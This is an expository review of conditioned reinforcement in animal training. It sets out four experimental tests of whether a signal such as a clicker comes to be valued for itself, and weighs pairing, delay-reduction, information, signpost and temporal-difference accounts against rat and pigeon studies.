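# Conditioned reinforcers in animal training and whether secondary rewards become valued for themselves

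## What conditioned reinforcers are and what it would mean to value one for itself

A conditioned reinforcer is a signal that an animal will work for because rewards such as food have followed it in the past. The click of a dog trainer's clicker can be one, and so can a light or tone that comes on in a laboratory cage shortly before food. Money is the usual human example. Researchers disagree about whether the animal wants only the food and uses the signal as a guide to it, or has also come to want the signal for itself, as a miser wants coins.

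### Training a dog with a cricket

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), B. F. Skinner described a training session that anyone could try at home with a hungry dog, some scraps of food and a "cricket", a small noisemaker with a high-pitched click. The trainer first tosses the dog a scrap once or twice a minute, in pieces so small that thirty or forty hardly dull its hunger. Then the trainer sounds the cricket just before each scrap. Once the dog turns at the click and heads straight for the spot where the food lands, the trainer can start teaching it to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer clicks and feeds at first for any movement, then only for turning towards the cupboard, then for stepping closer, and finally for bringing the nose to the handle. Skinner thought even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

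The food in this session is a primary reinforcer because it strengthens behaviour without the dog having to learn anything about it. The click meant nothing to the dog at first and became a conditioned reinforcer, or secondary reinforcer, by being paired with the food. The dog learned about the click by Pavlovian conditioning, in which one event regularly comes before another whatever the animal does. It learned to touch the handle by operant learning, in which the consequence depends on what the animal does. Shaping means reinforcing responses that are increasingly close to the one the trainer wants. Extinction is the decline of a response that is no longer reinforced, as when Skinner's trainer, before teaching a new trick, stops reinforcing touches of the handle until the dog gives them up.

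Trainers use a click because it can mark a behavior faster than they can deliver food. Skinner estimated that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reinforcer's effect, and nobody can get food into a dog's mouth at the instant its nose touches a handle. Many other signals also work. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, a review of clicker research, recount that a reporter from *Look* magazine brought Skinner a Dalmatian in 1952 and asked him to teach it to run up a wall. Skinner had it jumping up the wall in twenty minutes, using the camera's flash instead of a click.

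Reward is what the animal gets now, such as the food in its mouth. Value is how much reward the animal can expect from now on, so a click can have a high value without providing any food itself, because food usually follows.

Skinner wrote that the signal "itself then becomes a reinforcer", and in one sense this is a matter of definition. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* defines a reinforcer as an event that modifies the frequency of a response when it is contingent on that response. This definition covers the effect of the click but not the reason for it. Skinner's own check doesn't establish the reason either, because a dog would also run to its feeding spot on hearing the click if the click were only a signal that food was coming.

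### Means that become ends: Mill and Allport

John Stuart Mill took up this question in *Utilitarianism* (1863), before it was studied in laboratories. He was defending the doctrine that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why they also seem to desire virtue and money. He argued that people first want both as means. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and all its worth lies in what it will buy, but people come to desire it for itself because they associate it with those things. Mill offered two signs of this change. The wish to possess money is often stronger than the wish to use it, and the wish to possess it keeps growing as the desires that money could satisfy decline. He described a similar change in the case of virtue, and approved of it. People first want virtue for the pleasure it brings or the pain it averts,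 and may come to love it even when it does neither.

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore accused Mill of "naked and glaring contradiction" for holding that people desire only pleasure while also saying that they desire money for itself. Mill's answer was that money had become a part of the miser's happiness. This dispute is about how to describe what the miser wants, and we don't need to settle it to answer the question about animals. If a rat presses a lever for a light with no prospect of food, it hardly matters here whether the rat wants the light or the pleasure of seeing it.

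Mill also distinguished will from desire, and this distinction matters more for the experiments. People keep doing some things from habit after they stop desiring them. Mill's explanation was that the will can persist without the desire that first produced it, so continuing to do something is poor evidence, on its own, of wanting it.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) proposed as a general principle of psychology that means turn into ends. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, and that the remaining bond is "historical, not functional". A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and at that stage the sea is only a conditioned stimulus for food. Years later, as a wealthy banker, he still craves the sea. Similarly, a good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money.

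These are anecdotes, and the sailor may have liked the sea from the start. Allport's animal evidence is stronger but limited. Rats that learned a habit while hungry would often perform it when full, and rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Either result could be habit in Mill's sense. Allport also conceded that a plain conditioned reflex, the nearest thing in his paper to a clicker, does not become autonomous. The dog stops salivating to the bell unless food at least sometimes comes with it.

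The psychologist William McDougall, who traced every motive to an instinct, had objected that if practised means turned into motives, skills should drive people harder as they improve. Yet people do not go for walks because they have become good at walking. Allport replied that only an unfinished skill has a force of its own, which fades once the skill is automatic. This may explain what motivates musicians and scientists, whose work is never finished, but it does little to explain why a dog would value a click for itself, since the dog has nothing to perfect.

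### From the old question to four tests

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, frames the question in a way that experiments can test. He uses "reward function" to mean a function that assigns a number to each outcome a decision-maker considers. A fridge might score zero and the chocolate inside it ten, but people still open the fridge as a means of getting the chocolate. An outcome is an end only if its own number differs from zero, so the question is whether training ever changes the signal's number.

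Some simple algebra helps here. Let *p* be the animal's estimate of the chance that food will follow the signal, *f* how much it wants that food now, and *c* whatever the signal is worth to it apart from food. Then:

worth of the signal = *c* + *p* × *f*

If an animal values the signal only as a means, *c* is zero. In ordinary training *p* and *f* are both high, so the animal works hard for the signal whatever the value of *c*. Each of the four tests changes part of this sum. The tests are ordered from easiest to hardest to pass, but a harder test does not always rule out more alternative explanations.

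### Test 1: the animal works for the signal when no food comes

In a test for conditioned reinforcement, an animal that has repeatedly heard a tone before food is given a lever for the first time, and pressing it produces only the tone. The standard version, which *The amygdala* defines in its glossary, adds a second lever that has no effect, since an animal pressing out of restlessness should press both. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, Skinner described an early result of this kind, in which a click that had been paired with food reinforced lever pressing even though food no longer came.

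A signal valued as an end would pass this test, but so would one valued purely as a means, because the animal has had no reason yet to lower *p*. Rigoli calls it premature to conclude from such pressing that the signal has become an end, since the animal may be pressing because it expects food. Passing does show that the signal can reinforce something new, which is more than everyday clicker training can establish. Dorey and Cox point out that some trainers make it a rule to feed after every click, even one they made by mistake.

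### Test 2: it goes on after the chance to learn that food has stopped

Suppose the same animal keeps pressing and the signal still follows each press, but food never follows the signal. (In Skinner's session, both the click and the food stopped.) Eventually *p* falls to zero. Pressing should then drop to the level of the idle lever if the signal was purely a means, or settle somewhere above that level if the animal valued the signal for itself.

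The problem with "sooner or later" is that the decline can be slow. Suppose that each click without food removes a tenth of the animal's remaining expectation of food. After twenty clicks, about an eighth of the original expectation is left, so the animal still has some reason to press. During this slow learning, the animal behaves just as it would if it valued the click for itself, and habit can prolong the pressing further. An experimenter therefore learns more from the level at which pressing settles than from how long it takes to decline.

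Experimenters often score the test by comparing animals that still get the signal during extinction with animals that get nothing, to see which group keeps responding longer. Dorey and Cox repeat a warning that the animals that keep the signal may simply take longer to notice that the food has stopped, because less has changed for them.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because the experience that teaches the animal that *p* is zero could also reduce *c* to zero. In that case, the animal did value the signal for itself but stopped during the test. Rigoli notes that in Pavlovian conditioning, a response that has disappeared can return when the animal meets the signal in a different chamber, or after time has passed with no apparent change in the surroundings. Whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way is an open question.

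### Test 3: it goes on when it no longer wants the food

In devaluation, the experimenter lowers *f* and leaves *p* unchanged, either by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes the animal sick, or by letting the animal eat its fill. A signal valued only as a means to food should then lose its value immediately, without the animal having any new experience of it, because a signal of food is useless to an animal that does not want any. A signal valued for itself should keep at least some of its value. By this test, Mill's miser values money for itself, because his love of it grows as his other desires fade.

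Studies of levers that deliver food directly show how the method works. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes before a session to fill up on either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing or a different flavour, and each mouse went through both conditions. A mouse that presses less after filling up on the earned flavour than after filling up on the other is pressing to get that food, while one that presses just as much is acting from habit.

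In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour with one of two foods, then ten minutes in which they could perform either of two actions, neither of which produced food. The experimenters had to withhold the food because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that the action was no longer worthwhile, and a drop in responding would have been weak evidence of what they knew beforehand. Afterwards the experimenters offered both foods and measured how much the rats ate, to check that they had lost their appetite for the one they had filled up on.

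Even when a lever produces a signal instead of food, an animal familiar with the lever may keep pressing it out of habit, wanting neither the signal nor the food. Experimenters can rule this out by making the food unappealing before they first introduce the lever, so that the animal has had no chance to form a habit of pressing it.

Another possible explanation, and one that is easier to miss, is that the animal doesn't yet know it no longer wants the reward. Rigoli describes an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some of them then ate until they were full. When the lever delivered no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, but when it did deliver food, they gave up after a few trials. They had only ever had that food while hungry, so they had to try it while full to learn how little they wanted it. Allport's well-fed rats may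 have kept up their old habit for the same reason.

### Test 4: it takes the signal at the cost of food it still wants

In the last test, the animal is still hungry and must give up food to get the signal. It either chooses between an option that brings the signal and one that brings more food, or loses food by staying with the signal. A dog that wanted clicks only for the scraps would give up any number of clicks for one extra scrap. If the click had become an end, the dog would give up food for it whenever *c* exceeded the value of the lost food. This corresponds to Mill's other sign, that the desire to possess something grows stronger than the desire to use it.

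Confusion can produce the same behaviour. The animal therefore needs enough experience to learn what it is giving up, and the experimenter needs to check that it still eats the food when it gets the chance. Even then, the animal may respond to the signal automatically, without choosing to. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key, a small target on the cage wall, shortly before grain arrived. The pigeons did not have to peck the key to get the grain, but 68 of the 70 birds pecked it at some point in 160 trials, and most of them began between the twentieth trial and the fortieth.

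Pigeons eat by pecking, and pairing the light with grain may be enough to trigger pecking, much as a bell paired with food makes a dog salivate. A bird that lost grain through such pecking would technically pass Test 4 even if it never preferred the light to the grain. The evidence is better when the animal has to get the signal through an action it doesn't normally use to feed.

An animal that fails Test 4 by always taking the food may still value the conditioned reinforcer for itself, just as people who sell keepsakes to pay the rent can still value them. Its *c* may be zero, or it may be slightly less than the value of a mouthful of grain. Test 3 is a better way to distinguish these cases.

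## Theories of how a signal for food comes to work as a reward

### Value that passes from the food to the signal

The oldest explanation is that some of the food's value passes to a signal that comes just before it. Psychologists developed this idea in the 1930s and 1940s under the influence of Clark Hull, who held that a reward strengthens the bond between a stimulus and the response the animal has just made to it. Prével, Rivière and colleagues explain in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Backward Association* that, on this view, a click paired with food enough times not only signals food but also strengthens responses by itself, as food does. Skinner thought the click and the food only had to occur close together in time. In terms of the four tests, pairing on this view raises *c*, the worth of the signal apart from food.

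Early experiments supported part of this. Animals pressed a lever less for a signal if a longer delay had separated it from the food during training. But a signal that comes close in time to food usually also predicts food well, so the result can't show whether the timing or the prediction matters.

Prével and colleagues tested whether a signal must forecast a reward or only be paired with it by presenting the signal after the reward. Fifty people, mostly students, sat in front of a timer set to 180 minutes and could leave when it reached zero. Twelve mouse clicks could take three minutes off it. During training, a coloured disc appeared just after each reduction in time, and a disc of another colour appeared after clicks that took no time off. For one group the two kinds of trial alternated, so the disc that followed a reduction was a sign that the next trial would bring none. In the last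 phase clicking produced only the discs, and people still worked for the one that had followed the reductions. Pairing predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that requires a signal to forecast reward. However, people may have taken the disc as confirmation that time had just come off the timer, which would have given them a reason to like it that a rat would probably lack.

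If the click gained value in this way, the animal would pass Test 1, because the click can now strengthen a new response without food. It would not pass Test 2 for long, because clicks without food undo the pairing. It should pass Test 3, at least when the experimenter devalues the food by pairing it with illness, because the click's power no longer depends on the food. Feeding the animal until it is full is a less clean test of Hull's version. He thought that hunger energises every habit, so a well-fed rat would press less for anything. The animal could in principle pass Test 4, but if the click gets all its value from food, it is hard to see why it would become worth more than the food.

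Skinner also described generalised reinforcers, such as money, which get their effect from two or more other reinforcers. These complicate Test 3. Suppose a token sometimes brings food and sometimes water, and the animal wants it only as a means to them. The token's worth is then *p*₁ × *f*₁ for the food plus *p*₂ × *f*₂ for the water, and a large meal removes only the food part. An experimenter who forgot about the water would wrongly conclude that the animal valued the token for itself.

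In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner argued that generalised reinforcers eventually work even when the primary reinforcers behind them no longer follow. His examples included a miser who would starve rather than give up his money. Pairing alone doesn't explain this, because money that had stopped buying anything should lose its value, just as a click does when food no longer follows it.

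### Delay reduction

Edmund Fantino, who studied how pigeons choose between sources of food, proposed in 1969 that a signal gets its strength from how much closer the food is when the signal comes on than it usually is. If *T* is the average wait for food and *t* is the wait that remains once the signal appears, then:

strength of the signal grows with (*T* − *t*) / *T*

If food comes every 60 seconds on average, a light that comes on 10 seconds before food scores (60 − 10)/60, or 0.83, and a light that comes on 50 seconds before food scores (60 − 50)/60, or 0.17. The score also depends on the background rate of food. If food came every 20 seconds instead, the 10-second light would score only 0.5. In the rival hyperbolic-decay model, set out in *Choice, delay, probability, and conditioned reinforcement*, a signal is weaker the longer the animal spends in its presence before food arrives,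 and the background rate makes no difference. *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) describes the same split in theories of Pavlovian conditioning, between those based on closeness in time and those based on how the rate of reward during the signal compares with the background rate.

Fantino tested his idea by giving pigeons two keys. Pecking one key turned on a light after 90 seconds on average, and food followed after another 30. Pecking the other turned on a light after about 30 seconds, and food followed after another 90. Food took about two minutes either way, but the pigeons strongly preferred the key whose light came on later.

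A pigeon that pecks at both keys waits about 22.5 seconds for a light, which comes from the second key three times out of four. Food follows the light after an average of 75 seconds, so *T* is 97.5 seconds. The late light cuts the wait for food to 30 seconds, so the formula gives it a score of 0.69. The early light cuts the wait only to 90 seconds and scores 0.08.

In a chain schedule, the animal works during one light to turn on the next, and only the last light leads to food. Gollub found in 1958 that pigeons on long chains stopped responding. Fantino's formula also explains this result. It gives the first light no value, because food is as far away as it ever gets when that light comes on. If value passed back freely from food to the last light and from there to the one before it, the early lights should have kept the birds responding. Kelleher and Fry later varied the order of the lights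 so that each often came right before food, and their pigeons kept responding from the start of the chain.

People behave similarly, though the effect is modest. Alessandri, Stolarz-Fantino and Fantino (2011), in *Psychological distance to reward*, had sixteen participants choose between two 30-second waits for a picture they liked. During each wait, a circle on the screen changed colour for four seconds, at the halfway point in one and after 24 seconds in the other. Participants chose the wait with the later change about 66% of the time, even though it didn't bring the picture any sooner.

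Delay-reduction theory is less able to explain the effect of how often signals occur. In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) found that choice followed the rate at which each option produced a signal for food. The theory's formula has no term for that rate when the rate of food stays the same.

A bigger gap for our purposes is that the formula contains only times. It implies that an animal will pass Test 1 and will work harder for a signal that comes late in the wait. It also implies that the animal will fail Test 2, because a signal that food never follows doesn't shorten any wait. But the formula makes no prediction about Test 3, because it has no term for how much the animal wants the food, or about Test 4, because it has no term for how much food the animal gives up. It could be true whether the animal values the signal as a means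 or as an end.

### Information about food

A signal that shortens the expected wait also carries information, and some theorists have argued that the information itself is the reward. They started from a 1951 experiment by Wyckoff, which *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* describes. Pigeons pecked a white key that produced food every 30 seconds in some periods and never in others, with nothing to show which period it was. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red in periods with food and green in periods without it. The pigeons learned to press the pedal even though it had no effect on the food.

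According to the information account, the animals pressed because uncertainty is unpleasant and the colours removed it. But a colour that signals no food also removes uncertainty. If food and no food are equally likely, either signal carries one bit of information, the same as the result of a coin toss. An animal that wanted information should therefore work as hard for a signal that means no food as for one that means food.

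In several experiments, a signal for no food was not enough on its own to keep pigeons observing. Their preference for informative signals was also not greatest when food and no food were equally likely, which is when a signal removes the most uncertainty. These results favoured the simpler idea that only the signal for food had become a conditioned reinforcer, rather than the idea that signals are rewarding because they reduce uncertainty.

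*Paradoxical choice*, by Ajuwon and co-workers, reports a less tidy result with 24 rats. Each rat could press either of two levers, and both delivered food half the time after a ten-second wait. On the informative lever, what the rat heard during the wait showed whether food was coming. By the last sessions, rats that heard one sound for food and another for no food chose this lever 99.8% of the time. The figure was 98.8% with a sound only for food and 90% with a sound only for no food, although in the last case the preference took longer to develop. A sound for no food was therefore enough to produce a preference, but it was less effective than a sound for food. Neither theory in its original form predicts both facts.

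Conditioned reinforcement could still explain this result. When a sound played only if no food was coming, silence signaled food, and the rats kept their heads in the food tray longer during that silence than during the sound. The silence may therefore have become a conditioned reinforcer.

Another repair is to measure information about *when* food will come instead of *whether* it will. Shahan and Cunningham (2015) revisited the information account in *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered*, and others have applied timing measures to ordinary conditioning. A natural measure is log₂(*T*/*t*), where *T* is the expected wait without the signal and *t* is the expected wait once it appears. This is the number of times the signal halves the wait. If *T* is 60 seconds, a signal 10 seconds before food carries 2.6 bits and one 50 seconds before carries 0.26. Bad news lengthens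 the expected wait, so its value is negative, which removes the old difficulty. But this version ranks signals exactly as delay reduction does, so the two are hard to tell apart by experiment. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, rats learned at different speeds depending on how informative a cue was about the timing of food. When informativeness was held constant, doubling the interval between pellets did not change how many pellets they needed to learn.

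An animal seeking information passes Test 1 as long as it is still unsure about the food. It fails Test 2 because it has nothing to find out once it knows that food has stopped. On Test 3, a full animal may keep seeking information about food it doesn't want if it values any information, but it will stop if it values only useful information.

The account looks strongest on Test 4. Pigeons and starlings have chosen an informative option that gave 80% less food than the alternative, and rats have given up at least 20%. These animals are giving up food they still want in exchange for signals. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues have a more ordinary explanation. In the wild, an animal that learns its prey has escaped can do something else, so birds may not count the wait after a signal that no food is coming. Suppose the informative option gives food on one trial in ten and the other option on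 five in ten, with a ten-second wait on every trial. A bird that ignores the waits after bad news will reckon that the informative option takes ten seconds per meal and the other takes twenty. It has chosen what it takes to be the quicker source of food, which it could do without valuing the signal at all.

### Signposts

According to the signpost account, a conditioned reinforcer such as a click guides an animal to food, as a signpost guides walkers to a village, but acquires no value of its own. Michael Davison and William Baum argued for this account in 2006 after experiments with pigeons, and *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) reviews the case at length. In the notation of the four tests, the account implies that *c* is always zero.

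On this view, a rat presses a new lever that produces a tone because pressing seems to be a first step toward getting food, and the tone itself need not strengthen the pressing.

Shahan's main evidence comes from a research tradition that measures the strength of a response by how little it declines when researchers disrupt it, for example by feeding the animal beforehand. If conditioned reinforcers strengthened behaviour as food seems to, then changing how many of them a response earned, or how good they were, should change how well the response held up. Shahan found that such changes appeared to make no difference. He called the signpost account a plausible alternative, which is a fairly cautious conclusion, since the measure may just be poor at detecting the effect.

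Shahan also raised the possibility that food itself doesn't strengthen behaviour. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which food at one location meant that the next food was more likely to be somewhere else. The pigeons moved on after eating. If food simply strengthened whatever they had just done, they should have stayed where they were.

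The psychologist Peter Killeen holds a related view, that a signal marks the point at which an animal can move from one kind of action to a more potent one, such as from pecking to eating. He accepts that a well-practised action can eventually continue without its original motive, but he calls this a habit, much as Mill did.

The signpost account makes the clearest predictions. With *c* at zero, the animal should pass Test 1 while it still expects food, and fail the other three tests once it has learned the actual conditions.

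### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning comes from computer science, where it is a method for estimating how much reward lies ahead. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use it as a model of what animals do. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule, which in common notation is:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the present situation, such as hearing a click, and *s*′ is the next one. *V* is the learner's current estimate of the reward still to come, *r* is any reward received between *s* and *s*′, and γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the error, the difference between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learner adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of that error.

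In a simple example, a scrap of food is worth 1, a click always comes just before it, and α = 0.1. The click's value starts at zero. On the first pairing the error is 1, so the value rises to 0.1. On the second the error is 0.9, so the value rises by 0.09 to 0.19. It reaches 0.65 after ten pairings and 0.88 after twenty, and gradually approaches 1, the value of the food.

When the food stops, each click brings a reward of zero, and the rule produces the slow decline described under Test 2. About 35% of the click's value is left after ten clicks without food, and about 12% after twenty.

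The click can train new behaviour for as long as it keeps its value. For example, an animal might press a lever that produces only the click. For simplicity, we can assume that γ is 1, that the click starts at its full value of 1, and that the value of pressing follows the same rule. The first press takes the animal from a situation worth 0 to one worth 1, and this positive error raises the value of pressing. The click then loses some of its value because no food follows.

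| Presses so far | Value of the click | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Pressing gains value over the first nine or ten presses and then loses it. An experimenter who stopped after ten presses would see the animal learn to press for a click, but would see it give up the habit if the test continued to fifty. Both results follow from one rule in which the click never provides any reward.

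The rule also explains second-order conditioning, in which one signal gives value to another without food. If a tone comes before a click that already has value, *r* is zero but *V*(*s*′) is not, so the tone gains value. *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* counts this as a success of temporal-difference models over the older Rescorla–Wagner rule. Murphy notes that the temporal-difference rule reduces to Rescorla–Wagner when γ is zero.

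The order of training matters. If a tone is paired with a click before the click is paired with food, the tone does not become a reward, even after the click does. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found this pattern in rats. The rats worked for a cue that had come directly before food, and for a second-order cue, which had been paired with a cue that already signalled food, but not for a cue trained like the tone. This is a problem for a simple signpost account, in which any cue that an animal takes as a sign of food should be worth working for. Rats go to the food port when they hear a cue trained like the tone, which suggests that they can link it to food through the cue it was paired with.

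The rule stores a cached value, a single number with no record of which outcome it came from. If the food now makes the rat ill, the click's stored value stays at 1, because the rule changes a value only through experience and the rat has not heard the click since. The rat will press for the click at first and so pass Test 3, but only because the number is an out-of-date estimate of what the food was worth. That number belongs to the value function, and the reward function still gives the click zero. Rigoli proposes instead that conditioning can add the signal to the reward function. An early success on Test 3 fits both ideas, so to tell them apart, the experimenter would have to keep presenting the click long enough for a cached value to fall.

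The prediction for Test 4 is that a learner with enough experience will take the larger meal, because a click's value tends towards the value of the food that follows it and no higher.

Researchers are less certain how well the rule describes real brains. Many neuroscientists believe that short bursts of dopamine carry the error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely matched the error throughout a task with several steps. But in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters triggered bursts of dopamine while rats learned about neutral cues, and the rats later pressed for those cues no more than untreated rats did. If the bursts carried the error, they should have given the cues some value.

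The learning rate α is another problem. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 pairings to learn, while mice that waited about ten minutes needed only nine, so the total training time was about the same. Giving mice only six trials a day at one-minute intervals didn't speed up learning, so the benefit came from the longer spacing rather than the smaller number of trials. With an hour between trials, mice needed 3.6 pairings, more than the 1.3 expected if the number fell in strict proportion to the spacing.

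Standard temporal-difference models could not reproduce these results, which are also hard to reconcile with the rat study that found no effect of doubling the interval between pellets. The results fit better with a model in which the animal looks back from each reward to see what preceded it. We therefore can't treat the figures of 35% and 12% as forecasts for a real dog. They show the shape of the decline, but the number of clicks it takes may vary greatly with the time between rewards.

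### Where the accounts agree and differ

All five accounts predict that the animal will pass Test 1, so an experiment that stops there can't distinguish between them. They also predict the same eventual result in Test 2, because even in the accounts that give the signal a value of its own, that value fades once food no longer follows. If a signal kept its effect on an animal indefinitely, that would be evidence for something none of the five includes, such as Skinner's miser or Rigoli's addition to the reward function.

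| Account | Test 1: no food comes | Test 2: animal has learned that food has stopped | Test 3: food unwanted | Test 4: signal costs wanted food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Works for signal | Stops | Keeps working at first | Possible |
| Delay reduction | Works for signal | Stops | No prediction | No prediction |
| Information | Works while unsure | Stops | Depends on version | Pays for news |
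| Signpost | Works while it expects food | Stops | Stops at once | Takes the food |
| Temporal difference | Works for signal | Stops | Keeps working at first | Takes the food |
| **Same prediction** | All five | All five | Pairing and temporal difference | Signpost and temporal difference |

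## Laboratory tests with the food withheld or moved

### Pressing for a sound

In 1938 Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that produced a food pellet and a click together, and then stopped the food. Some of the rats still heard the click when they pressed, and others got nothing. The rats that heard the click kept pressing longer. In *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*, González, Seitz and colleagues (2021) describe this as early evidence that a click can reinforce behavior. But they raise the same objection as Dorey and Cox, that less had changed since training for the rats that still heard the click.

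The new-response test avoids this problem because the animal has never pressed the lever and has no old habit to keep up. González and colleagues tested 24 hungry rats this way. In training, a sound and a flashing light came on together for ten seconds, followed by a sugar pellet, 32 times a day for four days. The rats then had a new lever for two half-hour sessions, in which no food came and each press produced ten seconds of signal. One group got the sound and light together, as in training, and another got only the sound. A control group had trained with a different sound, so the sound their lever produced had never come before food.

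The rats that got the whole signal pressed much more than the controls, and still did so in the last five minutes, so they passed Test 1 with one reservation. The control group shows how much rats will press for a sound that means nothing to them, but only the successful group had a flashing light to press for. Animals may work a little for a change of light without any training, and *The Reinforcing Effects of Houselight Illumination* raises this concern about pigeon experiments. A fourth group, pressing for a sound and a light that had never come before food, would have settled whether the light itself explained the difference.

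The group that got the sound alone pressed no more than the controls. Their sound had come just before food 128 times, but that was not enough to give it measurable value. González and colleagues suggest that the rats had learned the sound and light as a single cue, or had learned mostly about the light.

Egger and Miller had found something similar in 1962. In their experiment, a tone came on before a light, and both ended with food. Only the tone could later get rats to press a lever, although the light had started closer in time to the food. They concluded that a signal must be informative, and the light wasn't because the rats already knew from the tone that food was coming.

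A rat in a new-response test may also be pressing as a first step towards the food cup. *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation* describes a layout that makes this less likely. The signal was a lever that slid out and lit up for eight seconds before each pellet. For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup, put the lever in its place, and gave the rats a port on either side to poke their snouts into. A rat that pokes to bring out the lever has no cup to go to, though it may still expect food somewhere.

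### Chains and brief flashes

Effects in extinction tend to be small and to fade, partly because measuring them weakens them. By the time Kelleher and Gollub critically reviewed the evidence in *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* (1962), researchers were getting more durable effects from procedures in which the animal still eventually received food.

One such procedure is the chain schedule that Gollub used with pigeons. González and colleagues describe a version that Zimmerman published in 1969. Rats pressed one lever to turn on a light, after which a second lever appeared that delivered food. When the light became available at fixed intervals, the rats paused and then pressed faster as the time approached, as is usual on such schedules. When Zimmerman made the intervals unpredictable, they pressed at a steady rate. Animals adjust to food schedules in the same way. But a light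 in a chain also shows the animal what to do next, so it is hard to tell how much the light itself reinforces the pressing.

In a second-order schedule, the animal completes a unit of work for a brief signal and gets food only after several units. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour therapists, describes a 1966 experiment of this kind by Kelleher. A short flash ended each unit, and pigeons pecked at a steeply rising rate within each unit even though food came only after many flashes. In another experiment, whose abstract is on the same site, birds had to make correct choices to get occasional food. On all but one schedule, they responded faster when each correct choice also produced a brief display that sometimes came with food. Briefly presenting the stimuli that accompanied food delivery also made their choices more accurate.

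To check whether a flash gets its effect from food, experimenters can compare a flash at the end of every unit with one at the end of every unit except the unit that earns food. The second flash marks progress about as often but never comes with food. Cohen (1976), in *Factors influencing responding under multiple schedules of conditioned and unconditioned reinforcement*, reported that a light kept pigeons pecking only if it had first been paired with food and some food kept coming.

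Because of the last condition, we can learn little about Test 2 from these impressive results. The animal still has good reason to expect food, so *p* never falls to zero, and a signal valued only as a means to food should keep its power for as long as the schedule lasts.

If signals were rewards in themselves, an animal should prefer an option that provides more of them even when the food is the same. Shahan and colleagues found that choice followed the rate of signals. But a review published a year later, *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), concluded that adding signals during the wait for food did not make pigeons more likely to choose that wait, and if anything made them less likely to. The reviewers did not find this surprising, because the extra signals did not bring food any closer.

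Mazur's experiment in *Preferences for and against stimuli paired with food* helps explain the conflict. Pigeons pecked two keys to start waits that sometimes ended in food, with a coloured light on during each wait. One key produced 80% of the waits, but a smaller share of its waits ended in food, so both keys provided the same amount of food. When both keys turned on orange lights, the pigeons preferred the key that did so more often. When each key had its own colour, they preferred the key that turned its light on less often if the waits were long, and showed no consistent preference if the waits were short.

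The birds could learn that the rarer light was the more reliable sign of food when the colours differed, but when both lights were orange they could not tell the more reliable one from the less reliable one, and more lights looked like more chances of food. A bird that liked lights for themselves should have preferred the more frequent light in both cases. The preference for more lights was also usually stronger in the first few sessions than at the end, as we would expect if it depended partly on an estimate that the birds kept correcting.

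### Lights that sent pigeons to the other source

In *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?*, Davison and Baum (2006) moved the food around instead of withholding it. They gave six pigeons two sources of food, which the birds switched between by pecking a central key twice. Each session had seven parts in random order, with a minute of darkness between them. Each part lasted for ten food deliveries and had its own ratio of food from the two sources. No signal showed which ratio was in force, so the pigeons could learn it only from what happened when they pecked.

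The experimenters looked at what the birds did just after each event. Davison and Baum (2007) explain in *Local Effects of Delayed Food* that after food a pigeon strongly favours the source that has just delivered it, typically for 20 to 25 seconds, before gradually returning to its usual division of pecks. They call this burst a preference pulse. If a light strengthens the pecking that produced it, a pulse towards the same source should follow the light too.

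In the first experiment, a light in the food tray came on with every food delivery. Over five conditions, the experimenters replaced more and more of the deliveries with the light alone. The light alone produced pulses towards the source it came from, but they were always smaller than the pulses after food. The size of the pulses did not change as more of the lights came without food. This is hard to explain if the light's effect came from being paired with food, because the pairing was getting weaker. It is easier to explain if the pigeons used the light as a sign of where food was, because the light still came more often from the richer source.

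We can work out how useful a single light would be. In the 2007 experiment, which used the same kind of session, the seven ratios ran from 27:1 through 1:1 to 1:27. At the start of a part, the next food has a 50% chance of coming from source A. Suppose the first event is a light from A, and the lights follow the same ratio as the food. Ratios that favour A are then more likely to be in force, so the chance that the next food will come from A rises to 75%. If the lights follow the reverse of the food ratio, the same light lowers that chance to 25%. A pigeon that wants only food should stay with A in the first case and leave it in the second.

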